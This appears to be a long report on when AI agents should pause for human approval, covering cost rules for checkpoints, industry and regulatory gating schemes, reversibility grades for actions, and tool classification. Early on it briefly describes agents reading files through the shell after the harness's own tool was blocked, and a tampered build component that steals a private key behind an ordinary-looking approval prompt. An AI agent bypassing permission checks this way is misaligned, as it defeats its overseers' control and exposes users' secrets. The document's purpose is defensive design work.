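Permission settings often treat reading as safe because it changes nothing. IMDA says that by default CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, may read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. It would have to ask before correcting a typo in the shop's returns policy, but not before opening the settings file that holds the key to the shop's payment account.

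The shop can restore the returns policy from a version history in seconds, but "a leaked credential cannot be unread", as Zhong and colleagues put it. The shop can cancel the key, but only after it learns of the leak. In 8% of the reports where the researchers could tell what the user knew, the user never noticed the harm. Most of those cases involved silent theft of credentials.

One defence of Tencent's defaults is that reading a key does not by itself send it to an attacker. CodeBuddy requires approval for network requests and shell commands, so sending the key out should trigger a checkpoint. But approval for a shell command can be permanent, and the command may not show that a secret is leaving. Zhong's group gives the example of an agent building a program that contains a component tampered with by an attacker. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, while a script inside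 the component reads the user's private login key. In several of the reports, an agent that could not open a file with the harness's own tool read it through the shell.

The safest course is to keep secrets where the agent's account can't reach them. If some must stay within reach, requiring the agent to pause before reading them causes little delay, because most tasks never need those files. Tencent recommends stricter settings for projects with access to secrets.

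### When a pause is worth its cost

Most actions give some reason to pause, and a reviewer's time is limited. A simple rule is to pause when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance the action is wrong, *d* is the chance the reviewer catches the mistake, *L* is the unrecoverable loss from the mistake, and *c* is the loss the pause itself causes. The left side is the average loss the pause prevents.

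Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong (*p* = 0.001), a wrong action loses $50,000, and a pause costs $2, for about two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves an average of $6.80 per pause, and one who catches 89% saves $44.50. (Both rates come from a trial covered under "Asking a person to decide".) The pause is worth $2 with either reviewer. If a wrong action loses only $5,000, the savings fall to $0.68 and $4.45, and the pause is worth it only with the better reviewer. The weaker reviewer breaks even at a loss of about $14,700, and the better one at about $2,250. A company therefore can't settle its list of checkpoints until it knows who will review the requests.

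*L* includes only what stays lost. If the company could expect to get back 90% of a mistaken $50,000 payment, *L* is $5,000 plus the cost of recovering the money. *L* therefore depends on factors such as the method of payment and the age of the last backup.

A pause can satisfy the rule and still leave most of the expected loss. With the weaker reviewer and a possible loss of $50,000, the pause prevents $6.80 of expected loss and leaves $43.20. If handing the job to an agent saves $20 of staff time, the agent shouldn't do it at all, because the remaining expected loss is greater than the saving.

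The cost of a pause also includes the mistakes it causes the reviewer to miss elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer checks ten of the $50,000 actions a day and catches 89% of mistakes, for a net benefit of $425. The company then adds 200 of the $5,000 actions, and the heavier load lowers the reviewer's catch rate to 50%. Each new pause still passes the rule, since it prevents $2.50 of loss and costs $2. But the net benefit of the original ten falls to $230 and the 200 new ones add only $100, leaving the company $95 a day worse off.

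The hardest number to find is *p*. In the Operator test, 5 of 100 requests led to a mistake that was irreversible or possibly severe. At that rate, even the weaker reviewer would be worth $2 for any loss above about $300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. A lower *p* justifies fewer pauses, unless people respond by letting the agent make larger payments. *p* also varies from call to call. A refund of ten times the kettle's price is far more likely to be wrong than a refund of the exact price.

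The rule suits the first two reasons for pausing better than the others. If the agent reveals a customer's address, the customer bears the loss and the shop saves the $2, so a shop that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely. An agent that opens an employee's private messages has exceeded its authorisation even if no money is at risk, so a fixed requirement to ask, or a ban, makes more sense for such actions than a calculation. The rule also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50, which is reasonable for a large company but not for a shop that $50,000 would bankrupt.

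### The value of waiting

A pause can be worthwhile even if the reviewer has no mistake to catch. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the decision whether to develop wild land. Developers can still build later on land that they preserve now, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Development should therefore require more than a positive expected benefit.

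The same reasoning applies to an agent that is about to delete old customer records. Suppose deleting them saves $300 in storage, but there is a 2% chance that auditors will need them, in which case not having them costs $10,000. The auditors will announce on Friday what they need. Deleting now has an expected value of $300 − $200 = $100, so a reviewer who must answer immediately should approve. Waiting until Friday costs $10 in storage, but the company then deletes the records only if the auditors don't need them. The expected value of waiting is 0.98 × $300 − $10 = $284, which is $184 more than deleting now.

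One way to include this is to add a term *W*, the value of what people will learn during the wait, and pause when p × d × L + W > c. *W* is close to zero when people will learn nothing new. It is also close to zero when the action is easy to reverse, because the agent can act now and change course later. To make use of *W*, the harness needs to let the reviewer hold the action until a set date, as well as approve or refuse it.

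Waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm. An agent that finds a leaked key should be able to revoke it right away, because an attacker may use it before anyone approves the request.

### What companies gate

OpenAI built three kinds of control into Operator. The agent asked the user to confirm before it finalised an action that affected the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. The agent also declined some tasks entirely, including banking transactions and stock trading. Under the rule, refusal suits actions where the loss would be too large even after review, and watch mode suits sites where an accidental disclosure could happen at any step.

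On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In another test, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because this is so close to the 92% confirmation rate, OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. If users catch 89% of them, the reduction is about 82%, and if they catch 13.6%, it is about 13%. The confirmations depended on the model's training rather than the harness.

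OpenAI kept this scheme in its next products. It listed the same three controls for a later version of Operator based on its o3 model, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent's safeguards as an expansion of Operator's. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*, a company spokesperson said that ChatGPT agent was trained to ask before making online purchases and to refuse banking tasks. More recent settings leave more to the user. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a "full access" option that lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval, with a warning that this significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks. With Astra, OpenAI has added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' agents use tools. Such monitoring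 covers far more tool calls than a person could review, but it replaces a checkpoint only if it can stop a call before it runs.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a different scheme to Amazon's cloud customers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review, medium-risk actions run but notify an operator, and actions that are high-risk or irreversible wait for approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers. The scheme's weakness is that, taken literally, it sends every email to a reviewer, because even a low-risk email can't be unsent. If a bad reply to a customer costs the shop $20 in goodwill, then even at an error rate of 5% and with the better reviewer, a pause prevents only $0.89 of loss, less than half of what the pause costs. The middle tier, like a log, helps only if the operator can still reverse or contain the damage.

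Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scores each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports that, as a result, the agent handles 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. The scheme is sensible overall, but Dayos classes everything the agent handles by itself as reversible, including requests for access. Withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't undo what the person has already read. A reviewer audits only a sample of these actions every two weeks, so that person could read a lot before anyone notices the mistake.

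### What official guidance requires

Singapore published the first version of its framework in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June. The framework is non-binding and suggests four triggers for human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is an agent that opens a database outside the scope of its work, so this trigger catches some unauthorised actions. It also catches actions with a high *p*, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

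People who are affected by an action but did not agree to it get less attention. IMDA's high-stakes trigger covers final decisions in fields such as healthcare, and one of its case studies describes how X0PA, a recruitment company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. But the four triggers include no general question about who else an action affects, so an organisation that adopts them should add one. IMDA also gives sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions without setting a minimum size, which raises the same problem as Amazon's "or".

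*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, is binding but much less specific about actions. It applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and would not normally cover an agent that issues refunds. Providers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article has no general list of actions that need approval, but it sets one strict checkpoint for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

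These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

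Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, compare these policies and find that companies and governments are converging on approval at defined points, based on risk and reversibility. They also recommend relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable, but showing reliability takes a lot of evidence. If a careful audit finds no error in 100 refunds, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate and a possible loss of $5,000, even the weaker reviewer prevents about $20 of loss per pause. The auditor needs about 3,000 refunds without an error to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and may have to start counting again when the company changes the model.

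## Grading whether an action can be undone

The rule for when to pause depends on *L*, the part of a loss that nobody can recover. Whoever sets up the checkpoints has to estimate *L* in advance by judging what people could put right afterwards. An undo command can leave part of the damage in place or destroy work done since the action, so checking that one exists is not enough.

### The definition in planning theory

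Automated planning is a branch of AI that studies how to get from one state of the world to another through a sequence of actions. A state is a list of true facts, such as "the parcel is on the truck". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action reversible when other actions can revert its effects and return to the original state. Write *a*(*s*) for the state that results when action *a* runs in state *s*. Then *a* is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions π gives

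π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

For example, unloading a parcel reverses loading it.

Undoing an action may take different sequences of steps from different starting states. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, examines when one fixed sequence works wherever the action can run. It does so only if the action's preconditions specify everything that the action and its undo sequence touch. "Set the price to 30 euros" doesn't meet this condition, because no fixed command can restore every possible earlier price, so undoing it depends on a record of the old price. "Change the price from 38.50 to 30 euros" meets the condition because the call contains the old price.

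The definition is exact, but it omits much of what matters for a checkpoint, starting with cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which every step costs 1 unit, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. To undo an order, the agent has to get the item back in its cart. The ordinary definition counts the order as reversible whether or not it has shipped, but undoing it costs at least 3 units if it has not (cancel, search, add to cart) and at least 12 if it has.

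Canonaco and colleagues also distinguish the best-case recovery from a guaranteed one. The item may sell out before the agent can put it back in the cart, so the agent may have to search again any number of times. Recovery can take as few as 12 units, but the worst case has no limit. They suggest that an agent ask a person before any action whose worst-case recovery has no acceptable limit. The worst case is a better basis for a checkpoint than the best case, which an optimistic developer is likely to use.

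An action can also become harder to undo with time, as when an order ships. In the formula, the undo sequence starts from *a*(*s*), the state immediately after the action, but in practice someone notices the mistake an hour or a week later, when the state has changed again.

The formula also doesn't specify who carries out the undo sequence. PocketOS, for example, had to rely on its hosting company, Railway, to recover its deleted data.

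The basic definition also doesn't account for what other people have learned. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues define a looser property. They call an action "rectifiable" if some sequence of actions leads to a state at least as good as the earlier one, meaning that every fact that was true before is true again. They allow extra facts because, in the problems they study, an extra fact never makes things worse. This assumption is wrong for a leaked password, because every earlier fact still holds after the leak but a stranger now knows the password. Planning theory can treat the leak as irreversible only if whoever builds the model includes what strangers know.

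Whether an action can be undone depends on which properties of the original state must be restored. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes an attempt to build an undo feature for Amazon's cloud services. The researchers found that starting a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) does not fully reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address. Their tool lets an administrator list the properties that must be restored, then checks whether an operation can be undone in that sense. For example, an administrator who wants to reverse a change in the number of web servers can ignore each server's creation time, but perhaps not its address.

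### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, adapt the idea of reversibility to the actions of AI agents. In their scheme, exact restoration has three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The party responsible for the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
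- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every price change in the kettle shop would meet the first condition. The agent would still need permission to change the prices back, and the log would not help with customers who had already ordered at the wrong price.

An action is *restorable* if the party responsible for it can restore the prior state exactly. It is *compensable* if that party cannot do that but can compensate for the effects at a known, bounded cost. It is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the prior state or compensate for the effects. Waghmare and Sufi use these three categories and add two more, for actions with no effect and for actions that are hard to recover from. The table gives an invented example of each.

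| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Rewording a private draft that has a version history | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, bounded cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
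| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Removing a colleague's access to a shared folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction without a copy, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing a customer list to the wrong company | Never act without explicit authorisation |

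If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. Waghmare and Sufi have released software and draft grades for 536 existing tools. The software makes fewer distinctions than the table. By default, it asks before any call in R2, R3 or R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the existing permission settings.

R3 covers cases where recovery is possible but the responsible party can't count on it. With hindsight, the PocketOS deletion belongs there. Before the command ran, nobody at PocketOS could have ruled out R4. It is therefore safest to treat an R3 action as irreversible when setting up a checkpoint, unless the outside party has agreed in advance to help on specific terms.

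The scheme is weaker on side effects. Suppose an agent moves a meeting, and the calendar automatically emails the guests. Waghmare and Sufi, by convention, ignore such incidental notifications and grade only the change itself, which the agent can reverse in a second. But if a guest from another company has already changed a train ticket, an outsider has acted on the change and the third condition fails. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts notifications may assign a higher class. For a checkpoint, it makes sense to count notifications whenever the recipient is likely to act on the message before anyone could correct it.

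### A second scheme and a ratio for the whole task

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions to study how much finished work an agent can adapt when a user changes their mind partway through a task. The paper calls an action idempotent (I) if it changes nothing in the world, such as reading a file, and reversible (R) if it has an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete. An action is compensable (K) if it has no exact inverse but a further action leaves an acceptable result, such as sending a correction after an email. It is irreversible (X) if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment. The label "idempotent" is unfortunate because it usually means that running an action twice has the same effect as running it once, which is also true of many deletions.

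The two schemes give equivalent grades to many actions, including buying a ticket with a cancellation fee (K and R2) and deleting data that has no backup (X and R4), but they differ on some of the most common actions.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing a customer the wrong delivery date | K, because the agent can send a correction | R4, because an outsider has received the message |
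| Making a payment that settles, to a supplier bound by contract to return it for a fixed fee | X, because the payment has settled | R2, if the fee is the only loss |
| Giving a colleague access to a folder | R, because the agent can withdraw the access | R3, because it changes who has access |

The schemes disagree about email because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues count a result as acceptable if it meets the user's new instructions, so a follow-up email is enough to correct a wrong delivery date. Waghmare and Sufi count whether the sender can take the information back, which is impossible once someone has read it. Their grade is right for a message that reveals a password but too strict for one that gives a wrong delivery date. A company that follows the suggested policy literally will have a person authorise every email to a customer, which is the same problem as with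 Amazon's rule for irreversible actions. An email's grade should depend on what the message contains, and the stakes should be estimated separately in any case.

By contrast, withdrawing a colleague's access to a folder restores only the folder's settings. If the colleague opened a confidential file in the meantime, the agent cannot reverse that, so R3 is the safer grade for granting access.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a single number for a whole task. The *reversibility ratio* of a task *T* is

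ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

Suppose the kettle shop's agent has four tools, which look up an order, look up the refund policy, issue a refund and send a reply. The first two are in class I and the others are in K or X, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. A developer can calculate the ratio before the agent starts, so it is convenient for comparing set-ups.

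However, the ratio counts tools and doesn't measure how the agent uses them. If the shop adds ten lookup tools, the ratio rises to 12/14, or about 0.86, although the agent can still issue the same wrong refunds. A tool that refunds five euros also counts the same as one that deletes the order database.

Zhai and colleagues also derive from the ratio that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. This follows only if K and X tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as they do of its toolbox. A programming agent with ten tools, one of which publishes its work, has a ratio of 0.9. By the formula, 1,000 calls should include at least 100 such actions on average, but the agent may publish only once, at the end.

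Experiments by Zhai and colleagues give the ratio limited support. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 used simulated tools to plan events, arrange trips and publish reports, and the user changed the instructions partway through. The researchers compared agents that rolled back the conflicting steps with agents that had known the new instructions from the start, using quality scores from 1 to 5 assigned by a model. When all the tools were in I or R, the agents that had to roll back scored 0.19 points lower. The gap was 0.77 points at a ratio of 0.75 and 0.44 at a ratio of 0.25. It was therefore wider when the agent had any tools that were hard to reverse, but it did not keep growing as their share rose. For setting up checkpoints, the share of *calls* that are irreversible is more useful than the share of tools, and it can be calculated from the agent's logs.

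### Testing recovery on files, code, databases and browsers

Waghmare and Sufi tested several claims about recovery by making changes and then trying to reverse them. Because they chose the cases to test those claims, their results show how recovery can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another person edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways to reverse the agent's edit on four versions of the file. The first, restoring a saved copy of the whole file, worked every time when nobody had edited the file since, but always erased the other person's work when there was a later edit. The second restored the copy only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to deal with. The third was a three-way merge, in which a program compares the saved copy,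 the agent's version and the current version to separate the two sets of changes. The merge removed the agent's change and kept the other person's in all four versions when the later edit was in a different paragraph, but made no change when both edits were on the same line.

If an agent makes edit *a* to a file *s* and a colleague then makes edit *b*, the file becomes *b*(*a*(*s*)). Restoring the saved copy gives *s*, but the team wants *b*(*s*), the file with only the colleague's edit. If the edits are in separate paragraphs, a program can work out *b*(*s*). If both edits are on the same line, the colleague may have been responding to the agent's wording, so there may be no clear answer to what they would have written without it, and a person has to decide.

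The database experiment is an even clearer example. An agent created a table in SQLite, a common database program, and someone then added a row to it. Dropping the table (deleting it and its contents) returned the database to exactly its original state, which counts as a successful undo under the definition π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, but it also destroyed the new row. When the harness checked for later changes first, it left the table and the new row intact.

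Even if nobody has added anything, dropping the table may not quite restore the database to its earlier state. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite creates an internal table to keep count, and that internal table remains, empty, after the drop. It is harmless, but in Daum's terms the agent has rectified its action without undoing it. Waghmare and Sufi grade creating a table as R2 because of such leftovers.

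Git, the version control system, produced a less visible failure. A commit saves a new version of a project, and a merge combines two lines of work. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps markers that record what it is combining. Waghmare and Sufi had given the commit tool a draft grade of R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes a commit. This worked in ordinary cases, but when the agent committed during a pending merge, the reset restored the files, the staged changes and the branch position without restoring the merge markers. The next commit would then look like ordinary work on a single branch, with no record of the merge, and someone who checked only the files after the reset would not notice the problem.

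The same command did worse after another contributor had committed, because it reversed the wrong action. It moved the branch back one commit, which removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, since the agent's was no longer the latest. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work was not lost.

In the last experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, then used the browser's command for reopening it. A draft in a plain text box came back complete in Chromium and Firefox, but the box was empty in Safari. A draft in a rich text editor (one with formatting) was lost in all three. If the page had saved the text in the browser's local storage after every input, the draft came back in all three. The comparison between browsers is rough because Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its ordinary windows and ran the others without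 a visible display. Still, the same "close tab" call can be harmless or lose an hour's writing, depending on the browser and how the page was built, so a grade for the tool alone can't show whether a particular call can be undone.

The file and database cases also show that the three conditions for exact restoration are not enough. In both, someone had recorded the prior state, the agent could write it back, and the later change could have come from a colleague rather than an outsider. All three conditions could then hold, and the restoration would still destroy the colleague's work. In their conclusion, Waghmare and Sufi add protection of later work to the requirements for claiming restoration, and it should be a fourth condition. An undo procedure should therefore check whether anything has changed since the agent acted, and stop if something has.

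### A refunded payment, a recalled email and a rotated password

Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer 385 euros for the kettle that cost 38.50, and the shop refunds the difference the next morning. The shop has a record of the right price and can send the money back by itself, but the customer was 346.50 euros short overnight, so the charge is not restorable. If the only consequence was a 15-euro overdraft fee, the shop can pay that too, and the charge is compensable. If the customer's deposit on a flat bounced and someone else got the flat, the refund doesn't make up for that loss. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund being possible does not show that all the consequences are bounded. An overcharge of two euros is very unlikely to cause a loss that the shop can't cover, but one of 20,000 euros easily could, so the amount affects the grade as well as the stakes.

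The direction of the payment also affects the grade. If the agent sends 385 euros to a stranger by mistake, the shop needs the stranger to return the money, so the action is R3 at best.

Suppose the agent emails one customer's home address to another, and the shop recalls the message a minute later. Even if the recall deletes the message from the other customer's mailbox, that customer may have already read or copied it. Waghmare and Sufi grade intended delivery to an outsider as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. The recall is still worth trying because it lowers the chance that someone reads the address, but it can't change the grade. If the message is still waiting in the shop's outbox, all three conditions hold, and cancelling it restores the earlier state exactly.

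An email to a colleague falls between these cases. If it contains a draft notice about opening hours, the information stays within the shop. If it contains another employee's salary, the colleague is an outsider for that information, even though they work in the same office. Whoever grades the action therefore has to decide who counts as an outsider for each kind of information, and the company's email domain is only a rough guide.

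Suppose the agent rotates the password to the shop's order database, replacing it with a new one, and the website, which still has the old password, stops taking orders. Many systems store passwords in a scrambled form that can't be unscrambled, so the shop can go back to the old password only if somebody kept a copy. Going back also doesn't recover the missed orders. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to credentials in R3. Under Zhai and colleagues' definitions, the rotation could count as exactly reversible whenever the agent still has the old password, but this ignores the missed orders.

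If the agent rotated the password because it had leaked, restoring the earlier state would let the attacker back in. The agent should instead give the new password to every program that needs it. The R3 policy of asking every time is also a poor fit here, because replacing a leaked credential should not wait for approval. The shop can avoid both problems by approving rotation in advance for leaks and giving the agent a list of the programs to update.

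## Sorting an agent's actions before they run

A checkpoint can use a call's grade only if the harness has it before the call runs. An agent can make hundreds of calls in a session, too many for a person to work out each time who saved the earlier state and who might see the new one. Software therefore has to assign the grades. It can look up the tool in a fixed list, apply rules to the call's arguments, have a model grade the call, or search for steps that would undo it. These methods are listed roughly from least to most effort, and the later ones use more information about the call.

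### A fixed list of tools

A list assigns a grade to each tool name. Looking up a grade takes almost no time and always gives the same result, which an attacker can't change by planting text in a web page. Waghmare and Sufi's registry, for example, covers 536 tools on 20 servers (programs that offer tools to agents through MCP). It gives each tool a class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), with a reason and a link to the evidence.

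In the registry, 333 of the tools (62%) are R0. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half (115, or 21% of the registry) are R4, and only 49 are in R1 or R2, where a mistake is easiest to fix. The R4 share is high partly because a tool's worst effect sets its class, so a tool that usually edits a private note but can also publish it counts as irreversible.

Any list of tools is incomplete, because developers keep releasing new ones. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats an unknown tool as R4 unless a trusted server has supplied information about it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 25 popular open-source applications with a sample of tools and worked out what each application would do by default. In 60.7% of the pairs with a destructive tool, the call would run without any enforced approval. If every application followed a similarly cautious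 rule and asked before using any tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among the pairs with a tool that only looked destructive, the share in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Asking for approval before running ungraded tools is still the better default, since a server can add a tool that deletes data the day after someone reviews its list. Grading the common tools quickly can reduce the extra prompts before users learn to approve them without reading.

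### Hints from the tool's own author

A harness can quickly fill the list from the labels that tools come with. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, the harness should assume the riskier answer. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers warned that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, so a harness should rely on hints only from servers it already trusts.

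Most tools don't carry useful hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints of 98,291 tools. Many had the "destructive" field filled in, but that field doesn't apply to tools that only read. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive or non-destructive label that applied to them, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, but excluding it barely changes either share. In a much smaller random sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server's tools in that sample either all had hints or all lacked them, so a developer can easily tell which servers need grading by hand.

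Few harnesses use the hints. Yao's group traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that a "destructive" hint made no difference in 39 of them.

The hints also cannot show that an action can be remedied at a known cost, so no combination of them translates to R2. When Waghmare and Sufi translated hints into their classes, they assigned read-only tools to R0 and any other tools that reach outside systems to R4. They assigned the remaining tools to R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they were not.

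They could compare hints with the registry for 481 tools. The two agreed on 363 and differed on 118, with the hints giving the higher class for 85 tools and the lower class for 33. For 61 of the 118, the difference would affect a checkpoint that asks before every call in R2 or above. Using the hints instead of the registry would add a pause for 41 of these tools and remove one for 20. Ten of those 20 tools were read-only according to their hints and R4 in the registry.

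### Why these figures don't measure accuracy

Waghmare and Sufi also had a person review 150 of the registry's grades. The reviewer left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The table breaks both comparisons down by class.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Hints that agreed | Reviewer's ratings that agreed |
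|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

Nobody has a set of correct answers for these tools, so the figures of 75% for the hints and 51% for the registry can't be read as accuracy. The registry's grades are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI. If a hint and a draft grade differ, either could be wrong, and even when they agree, both could be.

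The review isn't independent either, because the reviewer, Sufi, co-wrote the paper. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved batches of grades that an AI had proposed. Some differences come from assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery. But at least one of the AI's proposals was plainly a mistake. It gave R0 to `browser_find`, which searches a web page, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

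The 51% figure also understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises agreement to about 74%.

Of the 31 tools the table lists in R1, the reviewer agreed about one and moved the other 30 to classes where the agent has to ask. A tool wrongly graded R1 can run without a pause that someone needed. Anyone who adopts the list should check those 31 entries by hand first.

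### One command, two databases

A perfectly accurate list would still have a problem, because the same tool can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. Suppose the kettle shop's agent uses a tool called `write_query`, which runs commands that change a database, and sends it this one:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2026-01-01'`

On the shop's test database, the command deletes invented orders. A script can recreate them in a minute, the agent is allowed to run the script, and nobody else uses the database. The deletion is restorable, so it belongs in R1.

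On the live database, the same command deletes the shop's real orders from before this year. If there is no backup, the grade is R4. If the shop has a backup from last night, the grade is R3, because someone has to pick out the deleted rows and restore only those. Restoring the whole backup would erase today's orders.

The tool's name and arguments are identical in both cases. Database tools often take the database's address from a setting made when the server starts, so the address doesn't appear in the call. The harness can assign the right grade only if it knows which database the tool is connected to.

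The registry lists `write_query` as R4. Waghmare and Sufi let a company override a grade for a particular environment if it records the reason, but it can't lower the grade of a disclosure. If a lower grade depends on a saved copy, the harness must confirm the copy before each call, or the call returns to its original grade. In a test with SQLite, each update was final as soon as `write_query` returned, so a later rollback command could not undo it. A harness that had saved the old values could still restore them, provided nobody had changed the row since.

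An override can outlast the reason for it. If an engineer points the test server at the live database for an afternoon, the deletion still gets grade R1. At PocketOS, a mistake in testing reached the live database. Running two servers, each with its own key, is safer because it prevents this.

### Rules that read the arguments

Often the arguments do contain the difference. A rule can stop only the refunds that exceed the order's price, which a list can't do. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, 58 rules covering 40 tools lower a tool's class for particular kinds of call. For example, a call to the file-editing tool is R0 if it only previews the edit. The software applies the first rule that matches. If an argument is missing or has an unexpected form, the call keeps the tool's original class.

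These rules check for a form that is known to be safe. Checking for dangerous words instead fails easily. For example, a rule that blocks any database command containing "DELETE" lets through "TRUNCATE", which empties a whole table. Safe forms also need care, because a command that begins with "SELECT" normally just reads data but can call a function that changes it.

Yao's group provides the best evidence of how much a keyword search can miss. To sample tools, they wrote a program that flagged a tool as possibly destructive if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", if its hints or description suggested lasting damage, or if its code included a confirmation step. They then listed all the tools in 40 code repositories and found that the program had missed 265 of the 319 destructive ones (83%).

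A harness should do somewhat better, because nearly half of the misses were tools that the program never found in the source code, and a harness gets a list of tools from the server. But the program also failed to flag 134 (71%) of the 188 destructive tools it did find. Yao and colleagues built it to collect examples, not to protect anyone, and rules written for one company's tools could be much more precise. Still, general rules about names and descriptions are unlikely to be enough.

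Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the result shows that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. A rule that wrongly treats every "SELECT" as harmless would pass this kind of check.

Rules based on a call's arguments also can't account for information outside them, such as the contents of a script or what the agent has done so far. A search of the user's email is harmless unless another tool can send the results to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi address this case by classifying any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

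### Asking a model

Web pages provide the least information for lists and rules to use, because the agent's call may be only a click. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that deals with this by combining a short list with a model. The prototype browses the web, runs code and works with files on a user's behalf.

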